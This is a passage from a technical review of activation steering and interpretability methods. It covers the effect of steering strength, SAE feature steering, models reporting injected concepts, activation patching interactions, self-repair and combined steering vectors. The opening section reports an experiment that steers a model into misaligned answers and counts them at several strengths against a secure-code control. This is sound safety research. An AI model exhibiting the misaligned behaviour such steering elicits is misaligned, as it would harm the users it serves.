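| Strength | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers | Misaligned share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The counts of harmful answers at strengths 1 and 5 are almost equal, but for different reasons. At strength 1, the model answered coherently and almost never harmfully. At strength 5, its output was mostly repeated markers or nearly empty text, so there was almost nothing to count. Cao and colleagues warn against reading the low count at strength 5 as a return to safe behaviour.

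The number of misaligned answers peaked at 117 at a strength of 2.5 and fell to 40 at strength 3. Only 63 of the 313 requests still got coherent answers at strength 3, and nearly two thirds of those answers were misaligned, so the drop is weak evidence that the vector was losing its effect. Those 63 requests may not be typical of the 313, which makes the share hard to interpret too. Reporting the number of coherent answers beside the number of misaligned ones lets readers see both problems.

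The peak at a strength of 2.5 also comes from a single choice of layers. Cao and colleagues counted 105 misaligned answers when they moved the intervention to layers 22 to 25 at a strength of 3, but only one when they used just layers 24 and 25 at the same strength.

As a control, the researchers made a second vector from a copy of the model fine-tuned on secure code. At strength 3 in layers 22 to 25, it produced no misaligned answers. All 313 answers were coherent, so the lack of misalignment cannot be explained by the model's output collapsing into incoherence. However, the researchers did not scale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may have had no effect partly because it was shorter.

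### SAE features with the same label

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used a public model, Llama 3.1 8B, to repeat experiments by the AI company Anthropic. They found three SAE features in different layers that an automated system had labelled "references to coffee". They steered the model with each feature as it continued the prompt "My favorite drink is". Without steering, the model wrote about margaritas and mojitos.

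| Coefficient | Feature in layer 6 | Feature in layer 19 | Feature in layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cocktails, then coffee | Cocktails | Cocktails |
| 5 | Repeats "coffee" | Coffee | Cocktails |
| 10 | Broken text | Coffee | Coffee |
| 30 | Broken text | Broken text | Coffee |
| 50 | Broken text | Broken text | Broken text |

No single coefficient in the table makes all three features work. At a coefficient of 5, one feature ruins the text, one has the effect its label suggests, and one seems to do nothing. The layer 29 feature produces mentions of coffee only at coefficients of 10 or more, but with the layer 6 feature, the model stops producing sentences at a much lower coefficient.

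Some of this variation may arise because Ronge and colleagues describe the coefficient as multiplying the feature's own output, so equal coefficients can produce interventions of different sizes. Differences in activation length between layers may also contribute, but even the five coffee-related features within layer 18 behaved differently. Three produced coffee at a coefficient of 2. A fourth produced coffee at 5 but an invented drink at 10, and the fifth produced water at 5 and wine at 10.

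Small changes in strength sometimes had odd results. With a tennis feature, the favourite sport in the model's output changed from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis at 2. With a feature for the effects of coffee on health, the output mentioned coffee at 5 and hot tea at 6, and its grammar began to fail at 8. The switch to soccer could be an accident of sampling, since the researchers sampled only one short continuation at each strength and a slight change in the probabilities can lead to another common answer. In the coffee experiments, a coefficient of 1 often changed the details of the story about mojitos without introducing any coffee.

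Ronge and colleagues also question an earlier Anthropic test, which found that coefficients between −5 and 5 hardly lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. MMLU measures whether the model still works, so scores can stay high even when the feature has no effect. The layer 29 feature would look safe at a coefficient of 5 because it had not yet changed the model's answer.

### Reports of injected concepts

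Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude models whether they detected a push, whereas researchers in the experiments so far judged its effect by reading the steered text. He told the models in the prompt that the experimenter might inject a "thought" into their activations. In some trials he added the vector for a concept, such as bread or text in capital letters, and in others he added nothing. An answer was successful if the model named the concept and reported the injection before writing anything from which it could infer the concept.

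Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, but only at the best layer and strength. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked most often, and high strengths led to garbled text. A test at an arbitrary strength could easily have shown no ability.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the experiment on Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts. A strength of 4 was the most successful at layer 37, out of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At a strength of 2, the model reported an injection in 10.8% of trials and also named the concept in 4.6%. It never reported one when the researchers had injected nothing.

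The base model, which has not yet been trained to be an assistant, reported an injection in about 40% of trials with injections at strengths up to 4 and in 42.3% of trials with none. Its answers therefore carried no information about whether an injection had taken place. Without the trials that had no injection, it would have seemed much better at detection than the finished assistant.

For some directions, pushes of either sign led the model to report an injection. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model often detected when injected separately, and injected the difference between the two vectors with each sign. Both versions led to a report in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts the model rarely detected. Such an effect curve rises on both sides of zero, like the b² curve in the first toy example, so the gradient at zero would show almost none of the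 effect.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traces how the model comes to report an injection. Soon after the injection, certain features respond more as its strength increases, and they suppress later features that favour the answer "No". If this account is right, detection inside the network does not fade at high strengths, and reports probably become rarer there because the model can no longer write a coherent answer.

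Useful strengths also differ between models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B at strengths from 3.5 to 6 and Llama 3.1 405B from 3 to 11, using 821 concepts. Coherence fell as strength rose in both models, and Qwen began to report injections at lower strengths than Llama did. For Llama, the researchers kept only strengths from 7 to 10. They required a peak detection rate of at least 25% and coherent answers in at least 5% of trials at every layer.

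Llama's strengths below 7 presumably failed the detection requirement, since coherence was higher there. Anyone who reused Qwen's range for Llama would have concluded that Llama rarely reports injections. However, the strengths are raw coefficients, so the difference between the two ranges may come from the lengths of the vectors and activations rather than the models' sensitivity. The researchers also chose Llama's strengths partly for their high detection rates, so those rates do not describe how often Llama reports an injection of arbitrary strength.

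## What small and large interventions each show about a direction

When steering along a direction changes a model's output, researchers may conclude that the output is sensitive to the direction, that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs, that the direction can control behaviour, or that it represents a named concept. One of these claims can be true while the others are false, and researchers need interventions of different sizes to test them.

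### Four claims about a direction

| Claim | Interventions that test it |
|---|---|
| The output is sensitive to the direction at this activation | A very small push, or the gradient |
| The model uses the direction on ordinary inputs | Pushes between values that the coordinate takes on ordinary inputs |
| The direction can control behaviour | Pushes of any size that leaves the output coherent |
| The direction stands for a named concept | Pushes across the natural range on varied prompts, plus evidence of when the coordinate is high |

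The local slope is enough to show how sensitive the output is to a direction at a single activation. How much the network uses the direction also depends on how much the coordinate along it varies on ordinary inputs. If the response is close to a straight line, the slope times this natural spread gives a rough measure of use. A direction with a slope of 5 logits per unit and a spread of 0.01 typically changes the output by 0.05 logits. One with a slope of 0.1 and a spread of 20 typically changes it by 2 logits, although a ranking by slope would place it much lower.

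A direction controls a behaviour if pushing the activation along it by some amount reliably produces that behaviour, even if no ordinary input ever changes the activation in the same way. The neuron that turned addition into multiplication meets this standard, but that alone doesn't show that Llama relies on the neuron when someone asks it to multiply.

The claim that a direction represents a named concept requires the most evidence, more than any single intervention can provide. The activation's coordinate along the direction should be high when the concept is present, later layers should use that coordinate, and changing it should affect behaviour related to the concept and little else.

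### The case against large steps

The main objection to large pushes is that they may reveal little about how a model ordinarily works. It has three premises:

1. A large push takes the activation outside the range that ordinary inputs produce.
2. Outside that range, the network may carry out computations that it never carries out on ordinary inputs.
3. An effect that depends on such computations is not evidence of how the model handles ordinary inputs.

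There is good evidence that interventions move activations outside their natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that difference-of-means patches, SAE reconstructions and patches along learned directions all produced activations that differed from natural ones. Many experiments also use large interventions on purpose. For example, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steer each SAE feature in *Many Are My Names* by twice its highest activation in their data, so that the effects are easy to judge.

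An intervention can keep each coordinate within its usual range and still produce an activation that no ordinary input produces. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it lies 1.41 from the centre.

To show how an unnatural activation can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small network that adds the outputs of three units and chooses class A if the sum is positive:

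u₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Unit u₃ is zero on all four, so it does not affect the network's ordinary decisions. The difference of means, A minus B, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the effect of adding multiples of this difference to the two class B activations.

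| Multiple added | (0, 0, 1, 0): score | Part from u₃ | (0, 0, 1, 1): score | Part from u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 2.5 |

The results for (0, 0, 1, 1) fit the objection well. A push of size 1 changes the decision through a unit that class A also uses, while at size 3 more than half of the score comes from u₃. But for (0, 0, 1, 0), u₃ produces the entire effect even at size 1, and a push of size 0.5 does nothing. So a smaller push does not always separate the ordinary mechanism from the unnatural one.

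Grant and colleagues suggest moving the steered activation to the nearest average of natural class A activations. If the effect disappears, they attribute it to the unnatural part of the push. In this example the test is too strict, because it also removes the effect that came through a unit that class A uses. Both activations steered at size 1 move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0.

### Dormant pathways and the replies

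Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching along one direction can produce a similar illusion. They combine two perpendicular directions of length 1. Two prompts differ along the disconnected direction, but later layers ignore it. The dormant direction can change the output, but the prompts have the same coordinate along it. Let v be their sum divided by √2, and let Δ be the difference between the prompts along the disconnected direction. Patching along v then changes the activation by

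½Δ (v_disconnected + v_dormant)

If Δ is 10, the patch moves the activation 5 units along the dormant direction, even though the prompts do not differ along it. The patched activation has the same coordinate along v as the other prompt's activation, so checking the natural range along v would reveal nothing unusual.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the name task and found a direction that seemed to encode the position of a name, but it was in a feed-forward layer that contributes very little to the task.

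In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation and how often such cases arise in practice. Tanyel and Ayvaz offer another explanation for learned directions that seem too powerful. To first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. If one part has an effect of 3 and the rest has an effect of −2, the whole has an effect of only 1, so the first part has a larger effect than the whole even without a dormant pathway.

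In one example, a DAS direction in the final activation of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Only a normalization and a matrix multiplication follow that activation, so a hidden mechanism is an unlikely cause. Across the tested models, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, rather than to produce the largest possible effect, removed most of the excess. So an exaggerated effect can come from how researchers choose a direction as well as from how far they push along it.

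Liu and Chen (2026) tested the objection in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden units to four language models. Each unit stays at zero on every prompt in the test set and becomes active only when an intervention pushes a later activation past its usual maximum. Switching the units off shows whether a successful intervention depended on them.

In a test where models chose between "he" and "she", Liu and Chen trained DAS directions on the unmodified models and then multiplied the patches by factors from 0.2 to 4. For three of the four designs of hidden unit, the hidden units supplied more than half of the decision margin in 31% to 63% of successful interventions on the three larger models. Overshooting can therefore activate such units when they exist, but the figures pool all the factors, so they don't show how the risk grows with the size of the intervention.

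Measuring the distance to the nearest natural activation did not work as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through hidden units were usually closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that the hidden units let small, typical-looking changes alter the decision.

They then looked for similar behaviour in unmodified models by forcing later neurons back into the ranges they have on ordinary prompts with the same answer. The model's decision depended heavily on out-of-range neurons in at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. The figure was at most 0.2% for difference-of-means pushes, some of which were five times as large as the average difference between classes. This is the best evidence against assuming that a large push works through an unnatural mechanism.

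When Liu and Chen tried the same check on models with hidden units, it detected 80% to 94% of the cases in which single neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of neurons was unusual. The check also ignores attention. In Qwen2.5-7B, when DAS had to avoid the main directions of natural variation, about 30% of successes on a grammar task did depend on out-of-range neurons. The objection therefore applies more strongly to directions found by optimisation than to simple differences of means.

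### An overshoot that improved accuracy

A large push can show that a direction controls behaviour even if it works through an unnatural mechanism. For example, in *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned copies of three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on questions and answers. Llama answered 33.3% of other questions correctly after training on facts it already knew, but only 17.8% after training on unfamiliar ones. They then steered the copy trained on unfamiliar facts, using single SAE features whose activations had steadily risen or fallen as the share of unfamiliar facts increased.

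Steering with the best feature raised Llama's accuracy to 23.8%. The push was 7.8 units long, but the average activations of the damaged and undamaged copies were only 2.0 units apart. Steering therefore left the average activation at least 5.7 units from the undamaged copy's average, farther away than before. Across the three models, all 12 pushes examined were 1.9 to 4.1 times as long as the gap between the copies. The gains also held on questions that were not used to choose the features and strengths.

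Pushing activations outside their natural range evidently doesn't have to make a model's answers worse. Dimakopoulos and colleagues suggest that later layers may correct imprecise pushes, but they have not measured this directly. They also say their results do not establish how the model forgot. The feature that helped Llama most had become less active during training on unfamiliar facts, and the successful push lowered its activation further, so the improvement cannot have come from restoring that feature to its earlier level.

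Another reply to the objection is that the problem comes from pushing in a straight line rather than from pushing far. If natural activations lie on a circle, the midpoint of a straight line between two points a quarter-turn apart is 29% closer to the centre than those points are. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight paths with curved ones that follow the natural activations. Steering along the curved paths produced outputs close to the model's ordinary ones, while steering along the straight paths produced outputs far from them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports the same contrast for a model whose predictions should follow a distribution with a changing mean and a fixed standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line took the predictions far outside that family. A large change can therefore keep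 activations natural if it follows a natural path, but researchers have to know the shape of the natural activations to find one.

### The case against small steps

A small push keeps an activation close to a real one, but it may still change the activation in a way the model never does. For example, the model's output can be very sensitive to small pushes along Makelov and colleagues' dormant direction, even though activations hardly vary along that direction on ordinary inputs. This sensitivity doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

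The effects of small changes can also be a poor guide to controlling behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures in three model families how sharply a behavioural loss curves when a steering vector changes slightly. Steering along the directions of sharpest curvature reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested, at rates of 53% to 100%. Curvature is the same for a direction and its opposite, so it cannot be used to choose which of the two to steer along. A small change can also be too small to cross a threshold, as happens on an activation plateau.

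Small steps are easiest to defend when taken from many ordinary activations instead of one. If those activations range gradually across a threshold, some will lie on the steep part of the response curve, and the slopes measured there will reveal the threshold. If none come near the threshold, small steps will miss it. The resulting conclusions will be wrong about how the direction can be used to control the network, but not about what it does on ordinary inputs.

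This defence fails when ordinary inputs fall into separate groups on either side of the threshold. Suppose the output is tanh(x) and the coordinate x is always close to −3 or 3. The curve is almost flat within each group, but the output differs by 1.99 between them. The model therefore uses the coordinate, even though a small push from any ordinary activation barely changes the output. Detecting this use requires a push from one group to the other, which is large compared with the variation within either group but still ends at a natural value.

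### Influence and importance

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, October 2026) measures the response to a limited push separately from the loss caused by replacing a component. Each prompt lists which of three connections, A→B, B→C and A→C, are present. Depending on the instruction, the model must say either whether there is a path from A through B to C or whether A connects directly to C. The researchers measured three attention heads and one later point in the residual stream.

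To measure influence, they push a head's output two standard deviations each way along a direction that separates the two instructions. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the resulting coordinates at a later site, in standard deviations, then

influence = (z⁺ − z⁻) / 4

To measure a site's importance, they replace its whole activation with its average and record how much the logit difference between the correct and wrong answers falls.

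Influence and importance can change by different amounts when the instruction changes. Mohapatra and Bassett treat each set of values as a vector and compute how far it turns between the tasks. The influence vector turned further than the importance vector, by 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B, 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12 in Qwen3-14B and 0.8 in Falcon-H1-7B.

The contrast is weaker than it looks because the residual-stream site accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance vector, so changes in the heads can barely change its direction. In Gemma, that site's importance fell from 8.0 to 3.3 logits, but the importance vector turned only 4 degrees because changing a vector's overall size doesn't change its direction. When only the heads were compared, influence turned further than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the four differences was statistically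 clear.

The study also does not isolate the effect of intervention size, because its two tests differ in other ways. It tests influence by pushing along one direction and measuring a later layer, while it tests importance by replacing a whole activation and measuring the answer. A head can strongly influence a later site that matters little to the answer, and it can matter to the answer through directions that the influence test never changes. The two-standard-deviation push also does not measure a local slope. The formula subtracts the results of opposite pushes, so it would give zero for a response such as s², however large that response was.

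### Control and representation

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes steering as both a way to change behaviour and a causal test of classifiers that read concepts from activations. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) cautions that changing a model's behaviour does not show that researchers have captured or explained its underlying reasoning.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make this argument precise. If adding αv to an activation changes the distribution of outputs as α varies, then v is a control handle. Saying that the model represents honesty along v further claims that v corresponds to a variable the model itself uses to produce its output. A control handle may mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take.

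They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

At suitable strengths, SAE features in different layers of Llama each made the model write about coffee, so successful steering cannot identify one of them as the coffee variable. Even more clearly, steering can improve behavior without reversing the change behind the problem, since one feature improved Llama's recall when pushed further from its undamaged level.

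But an effect that varies with strength doesn't show that a direction is only a means of steering the model, because changing a variable the model uses should also have a larger effect when the change is larger. A more informative test is to move the coordinate along the direction from one natural value to another and check whether this reproduces the differences between ordinary inputs with those values, including differences in later layers. Joshi and colleagues ask for related evidence that the effect transfers to other kinds of input, remains specific to the concept and combines sensibly with other interventions. Much of this evidence would come from further steering experiments, so steering can help support a claim about representation if researchers do more than show that behaviour changes.

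Another experiment by Mohapatra and Bassett partly does this. They told Gemma and Qwen to report whether fact 1 was true, then added the average activation difference between that instruction and one asking about fact 2, without scaling it. In the opposite experiment, they subtracted it. Both models switched to the other instruction's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and kept the right answer on all 512 where the answers were the same. Random changes of the same size didn't alter any answers.

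The later layers changed as well. Two attention heads that had responded mainly to fact 1 now responded mainly to fact 2. The influence values moved towards those the model has when it actually receives the other instruction, cutting the squared distance by 93% in Gemma and 77% in Qwen. This is better evidence of representation than the change in answers alone, because a shortcut to the right answer would not need to reproduce how the components normally affect one another. However, the push changed the activations of many tokens at once and the prompts were all about the same kind of graph, so the experiment does not show that a single direction controls which fact the model uses.

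## How the effect of one intervention depends on other interventions and on the prompt

The effect of pushing an activation along a direction can depend on the prompt and on what else the experimenter changes. An interaction effect is the difference between the effect of interventions made together and the sum of their separate effects. It tends to shrink faster than the separate effects as the interventions get smaller, so experimenters who use small pushes can miss it.

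### A two-by-two test

The toy function Y = a + b² + ab contains an interaction. The table gives Y with and without a push of 3 along each direction.

| | No push along the second direction | Push of 3 along the second direction |
|---|---|---|
| No push along the first direction | 0 | 9 |
| Push of 3 along the first direction | 3 | 21 |

Separately, the two pushes change Y by 3 and 9, but together they change it by 21. The interaction is 21 − 3 − 9 = 9, or 43% of the joint effect. With pushes of 0.1, the separate effects are 0.1 and 0.01 and the joint effect is 0.12, so the interaction is 0.01, or 8% of the joint effect. Halving both pushes divides the interaction by four but divides the first direction's own effect by only two.

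An interaction can also reverse the sign of an effect. For example, if a push of size a along the first direction changes Y by a(1 + b), where b is the position along the second direction, then a push of 3 raises Y by 3 when b = 0 but lowers it by 6 when b = −3. At any fixed b, the effect is linear in a, so a good linear fit for the first direction does not rule out an interaction.

### Hidden interactions in activation patching

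Activation patching changes one component at a time, but it has the same two-by-two structure, because the choice of prompt sets the state of everything else. Researchers can restore a component's clean activation in a corrupted run, as in the earlier example with Paris and Rome. They can also do the reverse and remove the clean activation from a clean run by putting the corrupted one in its place. Removal is now the default way to measure a component's importance, according to Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Statisticians call its result the natural indirect effect, and the result of restoration the pure indirect effect. The researchers prove that the two differ by an interaction:

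removal effect = restoration effect + interaction

The component interacts with its bypass, which is everything that reaches later layers through the residual stream without passing through the component. In the toy example, suppose the component supplies a, the bypass supplies b, and both are 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring a in the corrupted run raises Y from 0 to 3, a change of 3. Removing a from the clean run lowers Y from 21 to 9, a change of 12. The interaction is the difference between these two changes, which is 9.

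The proof considers all the states between the two runs. Let δ_M and δ_B be the differences between the clean and corrupted values of the component and the bypass. Let g(s, t) be the output measure when the component has moved a fraction s, and the bypass a fraction t, of the way from corrupted to clean. The restoration effect is g(1, 0) − g(0, 0), and the removal effect is g(1, 1) − g(0, 1). Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus to their difference, once for s and once for t, gives

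interaction = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²g/∂s∂t ds dt = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the Hessian of the output measure, averaged over all these states. The interaction can therefore be no larger than ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × the greatest curvature in the region. In the toy example the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, which gives 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. The b² term is curved too, but it adds nothing to the interaction because it involves only one of the two inputs.

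The interaction can matter as much for a small patch as for a large one. When b is 3, removing any amount of a has four times the effect of adding the same amount when b is 0, so the interaction is 75% of the removal effect at every patch size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gradually moved six attention heads from their clean to their corrupted activations. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. A gradient taken on the clean prompt is the limit of the removal effect for tiny patches, so it also includes this interaction.

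Using more similar prompts reduces the interaction because it shrinks both δ_M and δ_B. In GPT-2 small, the researchers ranked all attention heads by each effect and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task whose prompts differed in one word, and 0.919 for the name task when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names. It was only 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used new names with none repeated, and 0.15 for the same test in GPT-2 medium.

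### What the interaction hides in GPT-2's name circuit

Earlier researchers identified 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as the circuit for the name task. They found some of these heads only by ablating groups, which makes the circuit a good test of methods that patch one head at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using corrupted prompts with no repeated name. The table gives each head's average effect on the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and its rank among all 144 heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

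| Head and role | Restoration effect (rank) | Interaction | Removal effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9, copies the right name | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 | 0.29 (12) |
| L9H6, copies the right name | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142) |
| L10H10, backup for copying | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 | 0.11 (20) |
| L5H5, helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 | 1.08 (2) |
| L8H6, steers copying away from the repeated name | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 | 1.21 (1) |
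| L10H7, opposes the right name | −1.61 (144) | 0.37 | −1.25 (144) |

L9H6 looks harmful when it is removed, even though it has the second-largest restoration effect. No head has a larger removal effect than L8H6, but the restoration results make it look useless.

Switching from removal to restoration therefore replaces one set of errors with another. Nine of the circuit's heads track repeated names or the tokens before them. All nine are in the top 26 by removal effect, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by restoration effect. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name for these heads to detect when they are restored.

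Swapping the names instead makes the two rankings agree, but all four heads of L5H5's type drop out of the top 26. Both prompts now repeat a name, so patching no longer removes the information these heads supply. The interaction disappears because the experiment no longer tests these heads' part of the computation.

Patching a group of heads together doesn't avoid interactions either. The joint effect is the sum of the separate removal effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more heads, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets. These interactions can be large. Ablating the whole circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is ablated.

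Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting interactions as findings about the network instead of trying to eliminate them. Researchers who test on artificial models may see little sign of these interactions. Of 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs for benchmarks, 99 had essentially no interaction for any component.

### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, later components often make up for part of the loss. This effect is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. They were surprised to see this in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might lead models to develop backups.

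Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Ablating either one alone leaves the answer correct, so a researcher who tests them one at a time finds no cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) identifies this as a general weakness of methods that change one thing and observe the result.

Self-repair can come from heads that were already active before the ablation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in GPT-2's name circuit that lower the scores of names the model is already likely to predict. When the researchers ablated the three main copying heads, these two heads had less to suppress, and their weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair on ordinary text for many heads in later layers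 across several model families, but the repair was incomplete.

A single ablation cannot distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to the missing signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, separated the two by varying the size of the change. They asked four models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set the core's activation to

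m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint of its values on the two statements and Δ is the value on the partner statement minus the value on the current one. At λ = 1 the core is unchanged, at 0 it carries no information about which statement is true, and at −1 it has its value from the partner statement. At each λ, they measured how much a later neuron, or another direction that a component writes, contributed to the right verdict. Between λ = −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

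contribution = constant + γλ

The toy function behaves the same way, because a push of 3 along the first direction contributes 3 + 3b. If γ is negative, the later neuron opposes the core, but less strongly as the core's signal weakens, which looks like repair after an ablation. One such neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from lowering the correct verdict's margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

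Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two other doses in the same range with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The response levelled off beyond λ = −1.

The size of an ablation varies from prompt to prompt, and on this scale its sign can vary too. Suppose a core neuron has the value 1.5 on a true statement and 2.5 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Zero is on the same side of the midpoint as 1.5 and four times as far from it, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 4 for the true statement and λ = −4 for the false one. An ablation meant to remove the signal therefore strengthens it for the true statement and reverses it for the false one.

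Ahmad and colleagues argue that such standing opposition explains self-repair in general. Their evidence for a proportional response is good on this task, but they chose the later directions for their links to words about truth, so the share of those directions that opposes the core may not be typical. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the law. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the heads labelled as backups in that circuit differ greatly. Ablating the copying heads changed the effect of L11H2 from −0.36 to 0.24 and raised that of L10H2 from 0.05 to 0.31, but changed the effects of three others by 0.02 or less.

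The corrections between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured also fit the idea of standing opposition, because they occur in ordinary runs with nothing ablated. The models learn these corrections during training. In OLMo 7B, they were absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%.

### Steering along several directions at once

If the effects of steering vectors added up, researchers could test each vector once and predict every combination. *PERSONA* (2026) gives an example where this nearly works. It combined an "inventive" vector and a "nervous" vector, which were almost perpendicular. The scores for the two traits were 87.9 and 44.8, compared with 88.4 and 45.6 when each vector acted alone. The vectors also increased carelessness, and the combined score of 11.2 was exactly the baseline of 2.8 plus the separate effects of 0.7 and 7.7.

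Other combinations work less well. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applied two vectors at once in several ways, and trait expression fell by at least 15% in all of them. One trait also often dominated the other. The fall is not necessarily an interaction, because the second vector might reduce the first trait by the same amount when applied alone. Checking this requires measuring the first trait with neither vector, with each vector alone, and with both.

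Normalization alone makes strong vectors interfere with each other. Suppose we add two vectors to an activation, each perpendicular to the other and to the activation, and later layers receive the sum rescaled to length 1. The table gives the rescaled coordinate along the first vector.

| Size of each push ÷ activation length | First push alone | Both pushes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.196 | 0.192 | 2% |
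| 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 27% |

Two vectors that combine well at low strength can therefore weaken each other at high strength, even when they are perpendicular.

Many trait vectors are not perpendicular. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between vectors for "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If each vector has length 1, adding the first pair moves the activation only 0.55 along each vector, while adding the second pair moves it 1.46. The same two coefficients therefore produce a weaker intervention for the first pair than for the second. This difference would arise even if the network were linear and the effects added exactly, so it is not an interaction in the network's response.

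Applying the vectors at different layers creates another problem. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) points out that researchers derive each vector from unsteered activations. Once the first vector has changed the activations that reach a later layer, the second vector may no longer point towards its trait.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) made the most systematic measurements in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. On each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active SAE features and measured the output. Across 18 combinations of model and task, adding up the effects of single features left only about 1.5% to 8% of the variation unexplained. Halving the amount removed reduced the unexplained share in eight of nine settings. The share was usually larger in early layers, where more of the network follows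 the intervention. For a copying task in Mistral-7B, it was 18% at layer 8 and 2% at layer 24.

The effects of steering were much less additive. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 SAE directions in Llama-3.1 8B on 1,400 multiple-choice questions, applying each direction at its own layer with a fixed coefficient. Adding up the directions' individual effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Including a term for every pair of directions cut this to 39% and raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.59 to 0.78.

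The output measure may explain some of the contrast with the removal experiments, which measured logits. If a wrong answer leads by 1 logit and each of two pushes closes the gap by 0.6, neither push alone changes the model's choice, but both together do. Accuracy then shows an interaction even though the pushes' effects on the logits simply add.

Interventions can have a stronger or weaker effect together than their separate effects would lead one to expect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), when one of three features was suppressed, the model substituted content related to the other two. When all three were suppressed, it produced sentence skeletons filled with placeholders. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), some single features steered the model better than all the selected features together.

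### Prompts that respond in opposite ways

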